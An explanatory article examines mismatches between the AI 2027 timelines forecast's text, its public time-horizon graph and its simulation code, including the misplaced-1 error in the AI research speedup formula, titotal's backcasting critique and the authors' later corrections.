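# Mismatches between AI 2027's published timelines forecast and its model code

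## What did the AI 2027 timelines forecast claim, and how did its code produce a date?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. In the scenario, AI systems take over the programming work of a leading AI company in March 2027, speed up that company's research, and within about a year surpass humans at every cognitive task. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of several technical supplements published with the scenario, estimated when the first step, the automation of programming, would happen. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote it with FutureSearch, a company whose professional forecasters contributed independent estimates. Lifland and Jurkovic also wrote and released the simulation code behind the forecast.

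Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, was not an author of the supplement, but his views influenced the story's 2027 date, which the simulation did not generate. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the supplement mainly explained the team's reasoning.

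On 19 June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, posted *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long comparison of the supplement, the public graphs and the roughly 300 lines of code. It argued that the model was poorly justified and that the text misdescribed parts of the code. Lifland, who had checked a draft for factual errors, replied the same day for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted some of the points, rejected the overall verdict and offered titotal a $500 bounty. The AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025, and the forecasters added dated corrections to the supplement that month. Lifland had already revised both of the supplement's models in May 2025, but the dispute is mostly about the April versions.

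### The April 2025 forecasts

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. They defined it as an AI system that a company could run with 5% of its computing budget, at 30 agents for each of its human research engineers. Each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

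The forecasters built two models of when such a system would arrive inside the leading company. They then made "all-things-considered" forecasts, using their judgment to adjust for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. The table gives each median, the date by which the forecaster thought arrival was as likely as not, with the 80% range in brackets.

| April 2025 forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
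|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon-extension model | Aug 2027 (Oct 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | Dec 2028 (Dec 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

None of the three all-things-considered medians falls in 2027. The AI 2027 timelines forecast claimed that 2027 was one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with a later median because the distributions have long tails into later decades. In Lifland's version of the simpler model, for example, the most likely year was 2026, while the median was August 2027.

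### Extending the time horizon

The simpler model starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled humans on software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and estimated each system's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds at a given rate. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour has an average success rate of 80% on tasks that take humans an hour. Lifland and Jurkovic used the 80% figure and added their own requirement that the AI finish the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human would. They counted in working time, so a year means 2,000 hours and a week means 40.

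The time-horizon-extension model extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Every simulation starts at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The central estimate of the horizon's doubling time is 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. This estimate is a compromise between the doubling time of about 7 months that METR found for 2019–2025 and the 3.5 months it found from 2024 onward, which was based on few data points.

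The two forecasters differed widely on how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real work, timed against the best humans. He raised this to 10 years on METR's scale, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real projects and the people METR timed were often neither top experts nor familiar with the codebase. Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months. He pointed out that METR's human testers themselves scored a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at much coding work well before it could handle projects lasting years.

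The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the trend:

- Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Lifland gave this a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 50%.
- Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this 45% and Jurkovic 40%.
- Under subexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% more time. Both gave this 10%.

The forecast's main conceptual argument for superexponential growth was that an AI that can do month-long tasks needs few new skills to do two-month tasks, fewer than it needs to go from one-hour to two-hour tasks. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that he had leaned towards superexponential growth. He gave the two main cases, exponential and superexponential, similar weight because he knew of little empirical support for his view and other people disagreed with it.

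### The growth formulas

The code first calculates how much progress is needed to get from the starting horizon to the required one. It measures this progress in *2024-months*, where one 2024-month is the amount of AI progress made in a month at the 2024 rate. If research speeds up, several 2024-months of progress can happen in one calendar month. The AI Futures Project later explained that the unit was a proxy for "effective compute", the computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable system with the methods of a fixed reference year.

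To get from a horizon H₀ to a horizon H takes

n = log₂(H / H₀) doublings.

If every doubling takes T₀ months, the distance is simply

n × T₀.

In the superexponential case the first doubling takes T₀, the second 0.9 T₀, the third 0.81 T₀, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

T₀ + 0.9 T₀ + 0.9² T₀ + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ T₀ = T₀ (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

Lifland's requirement of 10 work-years is 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times the 15-minute start, or about 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, exponential growth takes about 73 2024-months. Superexponential growth takes 45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶·³), or about 37. The same arithmetic for Jurkovic's 1.5 work-months, or 240 hours, gives the second row below.

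| Required horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| Jurkovic, 1.5 work-months | 9.9 | 45 | 29 | 71 |

(The last three columns are in 2024-months, at the central doubling time.)

The two requirements differ by a factor of more than 80. Under exponential growth that disagreement is worth 28 2024-months; under superexponential growth it is worth only about 8. The reason is that the series has a ceiling. However large n becomes, 0.9ⁿ cannot fall below zero, so the total can never exceed T₀ / 0.1, which is 45 months when T₀ is 4.5. Turning the formula round gives the horizon after t months of progress:

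H = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

As t approaches 45, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon goes to infinity.

titotal objected strongly to this property. The ceiling depends on neither the starting horizon nor the required one, so a system that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would pass a requirement of a trillion years by the same date. A Reddit user had tried something similar with the actual simulation, cutting the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

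The AI Futures Project replied that users shouldn't change the starting horizon alone. It argued that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a system starting from a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, and the whole curve should shift to the right. This reading of the assumption is coherent, but it means the 4.5-month doubling time and the 10% figure apply only to a 15-minute start. The formula doesn't link these inputs, so a user who changes one without the others will get nonsense.

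### From progress to a calendar date

A superhuman coder must also be fast and cheap, so the model adds time to reach the required cost and speed, with a central estimate of 4 months. Lifland and Jurkovic had estimated that getting there from human cost and speed would take 6.9 months, but they cut this by nearly half because AI systems were already cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks. With this time added, Lifland's central totals in 2024-months are about 77 for exponential growth and 41 for superexponential.

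The speedup step then converts 2024-months into calendar time. As AI improves, it helps with AI research, and algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor called the progress multiplier. In the central case, the multiplier starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 on Lifland's estimate, or 5.5 on Jurkovic's, when the superhuman coder arrives. The forecast assumes that algorithms account for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half, and the multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half. For each day, the code calculates the current rate of progress and adds that day's progress to a running total, stopping when the total reaches the amount needed for a superhuman coder. Because the multiplier rises with progress already made, even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

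Finally the model subtracts about 1.2 months, since companies may have better systems in house than the public ones that METR tested.

The speedup step has a large effect on the forecast date. According to the AI Futures Project, the original model with Lifland's parameters typically required roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. His median date of August 2027 was only 28 months after publication. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that AI will speed up its own development.

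Each run of this procedure gives one date. To produce a distribution, the code runs it many times with random inputs. It draws a growth type according to the weights above, and draws the doubling time, the required horizon and most other quantities from lognormal distributions, which produce very large values more often than a bell curve does. The results vary widely. With exponential growth, the number of 2024-months needed before the other allowances is about 23 for a run that draws a doubling time of 2.5 months and a required horizon of one month, and about 209 for a run that draws 9 months and 1,200 years. The median forecast is the date by which half the runs have reached a superhuman coder.

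### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

Lifland put significantly more weight on the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would score 1.5 on five of the seven tasks, about what they thought the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. The model then adds up the remaining gaps, measured in 2024-months. The largest is the time horizon gap, for which Lifland's median was 18. The code calculates it with the growth rules above, this time up to projects of roughly a month. Lifland estimated six more gaps directly: 3 for handling large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for juggling several connected projects, 1.7 for specialising in a company's own work, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. The code draws these values with a positive correlation, on the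 reasoning that if one gap proves hard, the others probably will too. The code then applies a speedup step to the sum and makes the same subtraction for in-house systems. Both models use the same growth rules and speedup step, so an error in either affects both models, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### What can count as a mismatch

Lifland and Jurkovic set out nearly all of this in prose and tables of parameters. They described the superexponential rule in one sentence, which said that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal complained that there were "basically no equations provided in the entire timelines forecast", derived the geometric series from that sentence, and found that the code uses the same formula.

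The speedup step was harder to check. The April text described progress as accelerating "exponentially" from an initial pace to a final one, and more than one formula fits that description. The authors did not add explicit arithmetic until December 2025.

Because there are so few equations to compare, "mismatch" can mean three different things in this dispute. The code can conflict with the text of the supplement, which anyone with both can check. It can conflict with a graph the authors published, which a critic can test by running the simulation and plotting the results over the published curve. Or it can conflict with what the authors meant to build. In that case, the written description may be vague enough to fit both the code and the intended model, and the evidence for a mistake comes largely from the authors' later account of what they intended.

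## What was wrong with the calculation of how AI speeds up AI research?

The main error the forecasters later admitted was in the code's speedup step, which converts 2024-months of progress into calendar months. The code made AI research accelerate too early, so the simulated superhuman coder arrived too soon. titotal exposed the problem in June 2025 by running the step backwards and comparing the result with the forecasters' view of the recent past.

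### The formula in the code

The code moves the progress multiplier from its starting value to its final value along this curve:

v = m₀ × (m_f / m₀)^(p / p_f)

Here v is the multiplier at a given moment, m₀ is its value at the start of the simulation, and m_f is its value when the superhuman coder arrives. The progress made so far is p, and the total needed to reach the superhuman coder is p_f, both in 2024-months. Each 2024-month of progress raises v by the same percentage. With Lifland's central values of 1.1 for m₀ and 8.5 for m_f, and a p_f of 60, that is about 3.5%.

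Because the multiplier covers only algorithms, the code averages it with a rate for computing power, which stays at 1 in the years that matter most here:

overall speed = (v + 1) / 2

On the first simulated day, the multiplier v is 1.1 and the overall speed is 1.05, so one calendar day adds 1.05 days of progress. That progress raises v slightly, so the next day adds slightly more. By the end, v is 8.5 and each calendar day adds 4.75 days of progress.

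The forecasters estimated the multiplier's values at the two end points, and the formula determines how fast it rises between them. In April 2025, they gave almost no argument for the shape of that rise.

### Running the calculation backwards

Backcasting means running a forecasting model into the past to see whether it reproduces what happened. The forecasters had not tried it before publication. titotal did it by making the daily time step negative, which makes p negative too. The justification was that 2025 is not a special moment, so the same simulation started in 2022 should give the same ratio between the speed of research in 2022 and in 2025.

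With Jurkovic's parameters, the overall speed was about 0.6 in 2022. For earlier dates it approaches 0.5, because v approaches zero and only the computing term is left. Yet Jurkovic had written in the supplement that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

titotal concluded that the model had AI progress running 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. That figure is slightly off. It fits a present speed of 1, since 1/0.6 is about 1.67, but the model's overall speed at the start is 1.05, which makes the increase 75%. Using the 1.1 that titotal quoted would make it 83%. The conflict with Jurkovic's estimate is actually worse than any of these numbers, because his estimate was about algorithms alone. An overall speed of 0.6 is the average of 1 for computing power and 0.2 for algorithms. Even allowing for rounding, the formula has algorithmic progress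 running several times as fast in 2025 as in 2022.

The cause is that the curve has no floor at 1. Going back in time, the multiplier shrinks by the same percentage with every 2024-month and eventually falls below 1. With Lifland's central values, it crosses 1 less than three months before the simulation starts. If the multiplier compares research using AI with research using none, a value below 1 means AI tools were slowing researchers down.

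titotal also offered a guess about how the mistake came about. The forecasters had set the present multiplier at about 1.1, the middle of Jurkovic's range, and apparently assumed that this would make the model agree with his estimate. But one value can't fix the size of a change. To get 1.1 in 2025 and 1 in 2022 from this equation, titotal calculated, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be 1.17, which is hardly a speedup at all. The simpler explanation, in titotal's view, was that the equation was "totally unjustified".

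Lifland replied that day that he and Kokotajlo had not had a chance to examine the section closely, and that the modelled speedup seemed intuitively reasonable. His May 2025 revision had kept the same equation within a more elaborate calculation, so it contained the error too.

### The misplaced 1

The AI Futures Project gave its diagnosis in December 2025. Lifland had meant to apply the curve to the multiplier minus one, which is the speedup itself, and then add the one back:

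v = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m_f − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^(p / p_f)

The code stored the speedups this rule needs, which are 0.1 and 7.5 in Lifland's central case. But it added 1 to each of them before calculating the curve instead of afterwards. Halfway through the simulation, the published code therefore gives a multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Under the intended rule, the speedup at that point is √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, and adding 1 gives a multiplier of 1.87.

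Lifland reasoned that going from an X% speedup to a 2X% speedup is about equally hard whatever X is. On his central numbers, the speedup has to grow from 10% to 750%, a little over six doublings, so each doubling takes nearly ten 2024-months. Early doublings, such as from 10% to 20%, barely change the pace of research, while the last one adds several times the 2024 rate of algorithmic progress.

A simplified calculation, which neither side published, shows what this does to the date. Take a single run with Lifland's central multipliers and a distance of 60 2024-months, and ignore the random draws, the subtraction for in-house systems and the slowdown in investment and hiring that the model assumes for the end of the decade. Each 2024-month takes 2/(1 + v) calendar months, so the total is the integral of that expression from 0 to p_f. It has an exact solution for both rules:

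- As coded: 2p_f × [1 − ln((1 + m_f)/(1 + m₀)) / ln(m_f/m₀)], or about 31 months.
- As intended: p_f × [1 − ln((1 + m_f)/(1 + m₀)) / ln((m_f − 1)/(m₀ − 1))], or about 39 months.

| Progress made (2024-months) | Multiplier, coded | Multiplier, intended | Calendar months elapsed, coded | Calendar months elapsed, intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.83 | 1.29 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
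| 30 | 3.06 | 1.87 | 21.3 | 25.7 |
| 45 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| 60 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 31.4 | 39.0 |

The two rules give the same speedup at the start and end of the run, and most of the delay comes from the middle. Getting from 15 to 45 2024-months takes 15 calendar months as coded and more than 20 as intended. The total difference of nearly 8 months is close to the 9 months the AI Futures Project found when it reran the full simulation.

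The delay is proportional to the distance, so it is longer in slower runs. It is about 5 months in Lifland's central superexponential case, which has to cover 41 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and about 10 months in his exponential case, which has to cover 77. The benchmarks-and-gaps model begins its speedup step later, when AI has mastered RE-Bench and algorithmic progress is already about 17% faster than in 2024. Its central estimates for the gaps total about 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate, which take roughly 22 calendar months under the coded rule and 26 under the intended one.

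### Bug or unjustified equation?

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a correction note to the supplement, with the arithmetic for 3.06 and 1.87 written out. They said a bug had led them to overestimate the effect of the speedups on the way to a superhuman coder.

That note corrects the code to match what Lifland intended, but it doesn't show that the code had departed from the published description. The April 2025 text described a pace that "goes up exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate" while the simulation crosses the remaining gap. The faulty formula arguably fits this description, since it raises the multiplier by a constant percentage. The intended rule is an exponential curve with a constant added, which readers could not have worked out from that sentence. A careful reader who checked the code against the text would probably have missed the error.

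The evidence that Lifland intended a different calculation is therefore indirect. The AI Futures Project conceded that the write-ups were too imprecise to prove it, but pointed out that the code stored each multiplier minus one. It argued that this would be a strange choice for someone who planned to interpolate between the multipliers themselves.

This is suggestive, but the choice may have another reason. The code draws the multipliers from lognormal distributions, which can produce numbers below 1. A footnote in the supplement explains that the forecasters applied the distribution to the multiplier minus one "since the lower bound on the multiplier is 1". Storing the values that way keeps every random draw above 1, whichever curve the code then uses to connect them. The footnote does show that the forecasters thought the multiplier should not fall below 1. The coded curve stays above 1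 going forwards in time but drops below it going backwards, which the forecasters never checked.

Two other facts make the authors' account believable. Jurkovic's 3–30% estimate, which was in the supplement from the start, fits the intended curve and is incompatible with the coded one. The correction also made the forecast later, so the authors weren't calling it a bug to defend their early dates. On the other hand, their explanation came six months after the critique, and a coding slip is less embarrassing than a badly chosen equation. Lifland took responsibility for the error, which the project described as a simple one he should have caught.

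The label determines how much of titotal's complaint remains after the fix. Moving the misplaced 1 is enough if its position was the only problem, but if the forecasters had no good reason for their equation, the replacement needs a reason too. For the replacement, they cited the intuition about equally hard doublings and the wish to keep the multiplier from falling below 1. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project called the rule the simplest method that seemed about right. This is a better basis than the faulty formula had, but it is still mostly judgment.

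### The backward test after the repair

The AI Futures Project repeated titotal's test with the intended rule. Before looking at the result, it collected estimates of past progress multipliers from Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three junior researchers working with the project through MATS, a mentoring programme in AI safety. The estimates treated research in the era of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as unassisted. The combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model at the start of the simulation, was 1.09. The project drew the intended curve from there to 8.5 at a distance of 60 2024-months and extended it into the past. The curve did not exactly match the estimates of past multipliers, but the project judged the differences to be within their uncertainty.

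Some of this agreement is built in. A curve that passes through 1.1 in 2025 and can't go below 1 can't make 2025 more than 10% faster than any earlier year. With Lifland's central values, the intended rule gives a multiplier of about 1.006 for the start of 2022, while the coded rule gives about 0.37. The six estimates also test whether the speedup changes at a plausible rate between those dates. But they are guesses by people connected with the forecast, and as the project acknowledged, nobody has measured the true values. The test shows that the repaired model matches its authors' beliefs, which the published model did not.

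The project also worked in the other direction, fitting the curve to two past estimates, 1.0008 for GPT-3 and 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extending it sixty 2024-months into the future. It said the result looked "pretty good given the simplicity of the method". If progress between the two release dates was steady, the multiplier works out to about 14 at the end of the extension. That is well above Lifland's central estimate of 8.5 but within his 80% range of 2.5 to 40.

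The model's time horizon curves can be compared with METR's historical measurements. Before the fix, titotal found that the superexponential curve, with the speedup step included, did not match those measurements at all, while the exponential curve came closer. The AI Futures Project reproduced this pattern with Lifland's parameters. After the fix, the superexponential curve fitted well. The exponential curve fitted better from 2024 onward but much worse at the three earliest data points.

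The reversal happened because the faulty formula made past progress too slow. In the exponential case, the horizon doubles every 4.5 2024-months, which is faster than the 7 calendar months METR measured for 2019–2025. At an overall speed of 0.6, that doubling takes 7.5 calendar months, so the bug hid the mismatch. In the superexponential case, doubling times already get longer going back in time, from 4.5 months to 5, 5.6, 6.2 and so on. The bug lengthened them further, which made the curve much too flat.

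The AI Futures Project said that the good superexponential fit was "in significant part due to luck", because nobody had tested it before publication, and that such a test would have revealed the bug. An earlier fit in titotal's critique had suggested that the match would be good. Without any speedup step, the superexponential curve that best fitted METR's data had a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4% per doubling, close to the forecasters' 4.5 months and 10%. The repaired multiplier hardly changes before 2025, so the repaired backcast is nearly the same as titotal's curve.

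However, a good fit to only 11 data points is weak evidence about the future. titotal fitted a second curve, also with three adjustable parameters, to the same data and got an almost identical match. By 2030, the superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon, while titotal's reaches a time horizon of a few months.

The two sides also disagree about how much a bad backcast should count. The AI Futures Project argued that the exponential case should fit the distant past poorly, because it assumes the trend recently became faster. It also gave little weight to the oldest models, and noted that METR's trend joins three sets of tasks with different properties. These are fair reasons not to demand a close match for the time horizon, but they don't justify the multiplier's bad backcast. The project accepted this, since it had never meant to claim that AI's effect on research followed a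 different pattern before 2025.

### The baseline for the starting multiplier

The AI Futures Project admitted a second, smaller flaw in the same step. The starting multiplier of 1.1 measured how much faster research went than it would have without AI. But the code applied it to 2024-months, which are defined by the pace of research in 2024, when researchers were already using AI tools. The project later estimated that the multiplier was about 1.03 to 1.08 during 2024, so the starting value relative to that year should have been between 1.02 and 1.07.

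Moving the misplaced 1 doesn't correct this, because the repaired rule still starts from 1.1. The effect is small, though. If the multiplier was 1.05 in 2024, dividing the whole repaired curve by 1.05 adds about a month to the 39 months in the simplified calculation. On the model's own scale, a multiplier slightly below 1 would have been correct for 2022, because AI helped research less in 2022 than in 2024, but a reasonable value would have been about 0.95, not 0.2.

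The project soon replaced the repaired rule. Its next model, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), represents the automation of research in more detail and allows for diminishing returns to research effort. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models did, largely because its estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point are lower.

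## Where else did the text, the graphs and the code disagree, and what did the authors concede?

Far more people saw the time horizon graph in the AI 2027 scenario than read the code containing the speedup error. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the graph in a box explaining why they forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027. It showed METR's measurements of past AI systems and a steepening curve that reached tasks several years long by March 2027. The simulation had not produced this curve, but readers could easily take it for the model's output because the box began by describing the timelines forecast.

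### The public time horizon graph

Lifland confirmed this to titotal before the critique came out. The team had drawn a simpler curve. According to the caption, each doubling of the horizon got 15% easier, whereas the model's superexponential runs used 10%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, cutting each later doubling time by 15% takes the horizon to infinity in 30 months, compared with 45 months at 10%. The AI Futures Project later explained that the simplified curve left out AI's effect on research, and that the higher percentage was a crude substitute for it. The team chose a curve that would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the story. Lifland had planned to plot a real run but ran out of time before the launch.

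The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, twice its actual 80% horizon, until the team corrected it in July 2025. It omitted the two oldest systems METR measured, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The team told titotal that their horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal didn't see why GPT-3's 2 seconds was meaningless when the graph kept GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds, and pointed out that the curve looks worse with the missing points restored. The team later gave a better reason for distrusting the oldest points: METR measured them with a separate set of very short tasks. But it admitted that this also applies to some extent to GPT-3.5.

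Months after the critique, the team discovered that the curve didn't follow its caption. The plotting code had applied the 15% rule to doublings of the *logarithm* of the horizon, which are much bigger steps. For example, a horizon of 8 seconds, or 2³, has a base-2 logarithm of 3. Doubling the logarithm to 6 gives 2⁶, or 64 seconds. Doubling it again gives 2¹² seconds, a little over an hour, and a third doubling gives 2²⁴ seconds, more than two work-years. Getting from 8 seconds to 2²⁴ seconds takes 21 ordinary doublings. The exact steps depend on the unit of time, but the error occurs with any unit. Measured in ordinary doublings, the plotted curve therefore sped up by more than 15% per doubling at short horizons and by much less at long ones.

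titotal had noticed a symptom of this in June. On the graph, going from 8 to 16 seconds took about 1.5 years and going from 16 to 30 seconds took about one year, a drop of a third where the caption promised 15%. The plotting code contained a smaller slip as well. It used the formula e^(0.395 × t^1.15) for the height of the curve on the logarithmic axis, which made little difference over the range shown. Oddly, this formula stays finite at every date, while the model's superexponential curve does not.

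To compare the drawn curve with the model, the project selected the simulation runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. It then found the most central run, which had the smallest total distance from all the others. The drawn curve lay at the edge of the group, with longer horizons during 2025 and similar ones by the start of 2027. A curve that followed the caption correctly would have been well within the group, though still above the central run in the near term. Lifland had made a similar comparison in June and agreed that the graph wasn't representative.

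These discrepancies matter more because two of the scenario's authors used the graph to interpret new results. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a more engaging style, wrote that OpenAI's newest models were "on the faster curve we predicted", not on METR's slower seven-month trend. Kokotajlo posted that it was "way too early to call", but that new data seemed consistent with AI 2027's superexponential prediction. titotal objected that a match with this curve was no evidence for the model, because the model had not generated the curve.

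The project apologised for the graph but argued that it had "understated our case". The drawn curve was above the model's central run in 2025, so new AI models that landed on the drawn curve would have been above the central run, and plotting the real run would have made them look like stronger evidence for short timelines. That is correct, but a data point well above a model's curve is also a miss for that model, so it supports faster progress in general more than it supports Lifland and Jurkovic's forecasting method. Lifland had said in June that the correct graph would have justified only "a very slight update" towards shorter timelines. The project also accepted that the new data were minor evidence, and mostly about how fast the horizon was doubling, whereas Kokotajlo's post had been about the shape of the curve.

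One new model isn't enough to establish even the doubling time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The project calculated that this implied a doubling time of about 7 months measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, or about 4 months measured from the forecast's publication on 1 April. In another small error, the project counted 3.2 months from April to August instead of 4.2. Correcting this raises the second figure to a little over 5 months.

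In December 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues updated the graph. The new version has an actual run from the timelines model, trajectories for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, and a note about the mistake in the original curve.

### The RE-Bench fit that the code didn't use

The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts when AI reaches a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, which the forecasters called saturation. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling, to the best AI scores so far, but they put different dates into the simulation. The code uses a date range entered for each forecaster and contains no RE-Bench data or curve fitting.

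| Source of the estimate | 80% range for saturation |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit, as titotal read it from the graph | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal first called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the supplement, on the grounds that the write-up had left out the dates used in the simulation. That was wrong. The dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal retracted the claim and apologised, but still held that the write-up gave the impression that the fit fed into the model.

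The AI Futures Project agreed that the text was unclear but disputed the impression that the forecasts came straight from the fitted curve. The forecasters had published their own ranges directly below the fit, and the two had different dates, which couldn't have happened if both had used the same curve. According to the supplement, one reason to depart from the fit was that the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new top score, so the curve probably overestimated the pace of progress. That can explain why Lifland's dates were later than the fit's, but not why Jurkovic's range was earlier at both ends. Lifland also thought the fit allowed for too little uncertainty. The project said it had added a sentence describing the forecasts as "informed by but not only derived from" the fit.

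The fit depended heavily on judgment. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, which nobody had observed. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the curve levelled off almost immediately at about 0.5, so it never reached the score that counted as saturation. Lifland replied that this result made no sense, because METR's own reference solutions score 1.0 and higher scores seemed possible. He was right to reject the unconstrained fit, but it does show that the scores alone did little to determine the predicted date.

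The project conceded more on the purpose of the RE-Bench step. titotal asked why the forecasters guessed a future date, and then the time horizon and doubling time at that date, when they could have started from METR's present-day measurements. The project "basically" agreed and said the step remained partly because time had been short. Lifland had earlier said the step came from a version of the model that predated METR's time horizon paper. The next model did not include the step.

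The step also contradicted the assumption of exponential growth. At saturation, the code used a central doubling time of 3 months for every growth type, down from about 4.5 months at the start of the forecast. Doubling times are expected to shorten under superexponential growth, but they are constant by definition under exponential growth. The forecasters had wanted a single estimate that balanced the possibilities. The project acknowledged that this was not ideal, and said that keeping the original doubling time would have made little difference to the results.

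### Changes to the wording

Three of the December edits to the supplement added only a few words each:

- **"Before taking into account AI R&D automation."** Lifland and Jurkovic added this to the row on growth types, because even their "exponential" case accelerates on the calendar.
- **"Extended as a long-term trend."** The forecasters had estimated the doubling time "as of Mar 2025", and the code then used it as the basis for all future growth. titotal compared this to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which has had many short bursts above its long-term rate.
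- **"Within this range."** The supplement had claimed that changing the RE-Bench ceiling "doesn't change the forecast much". The forecasters had tried only ceilings well above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, as titotal pointed out, AI would never reach saturation. The project thought that the context made the range clear. Even within it, a change of 0.25 moved the date by about half a year, which is a lot for a fit whose whole 80% range is about a year.

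Lifland and Jurkovic also clarified that the benchmarks-and-gaps model measures time horizons against top experts, while the simpler model measures them against METR's testers. This affects one of titotal's graphs, which compared the benchmarks-and-gaps curves with METR's data. The project estimated that a fair comparison would raise the curves by a factor of perhaps five, which would make the superexponential curve fit recent data better and data from before 2023 worse.

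Another December note corrected Lifland's reasoning about cost and speed. He had estimated the time needed for a 30-fold fall in cost and then adjusted for speed, when he should have worked with speed and the number of copies. His corrected method treats doubling the speed as equivalent to quadrupling the number of copies, so 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed requires 30 × 30², or 27,000, times as much parallel labour. Reaching that target takes about 0.7 years at the rate of improvement seen on RE-Bench, and about 1.9 years at the rate in data from the research group Epoch AI. Both are longer than his published 6.9 months, which he left in the table.

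The forecasters withdrew one argument altogether. A footnote had claimed that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that accounting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. It compared GPT-4's rumoured seven-month wait with one month for xAI's Grok 3. titotal argued that the effect runs the other way. If a company releases two models 12 months apart, the first after a seven-month wait and the second after one month, it finished them 18 months apart, so progress was slower than it looks from the release dates. Lifland agreed in June to remove the footnote, but in December the forecasters kept it and marked it as mistaken.

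| Item | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Curve on the public graph | Bug | Apology and new graph |
| Cost and speed estimate | Bug | Corrected figures in a note |
| Separate RE-Bench dates | Unclear wording | Clarification; step later dropped |
| Growth type, doubling time, RE-Bench ceiling | Unclear wording | Short qualifiers |
| Shorter wait before release | Withdrawn argument | Marked as mistaken |
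| Adjusting the RE-Bench fit by judgment | Rejected criticism | Authors defended it |
| Too much weight on superexponential growth | Rejected criticism | Authors wanted more weight |

### Did the write-up misrepresent the code?

titotal wrote that the supplement "straight up misrepresents" parts of the code. The AI Futures Project was unsure which parts this meant. It went through the RE-Bench dates and the three short wording changes, and concluded that the explanation could have been much better but contained no outright misrepresentation. Lifland had put the problems down to "lack of polish rather than malice".

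The project has the better case on the individual sentences. titotal's most serious example failed once the missing dates were found in a table, and a careful reader could have worked out most of the rest. But the ambiguities tended to make the forecast look closer to the data than it was. Readers saw a fitted curve that the simulation did not use, and a growth type that had the same name as METR's trend but rose faster in practice.

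The graph is harder to defend. The authors argued that they had never claimed the model produced the curve, and that most people who saw it on social media wouldn't have known about the model. But those people also had no way to tell that the curve was only an illustration. One commenter called it deceptive. The evidence suggests the launch was rushed, but the authors kept using the graph as a prediction afterwards, when they had time to check it.

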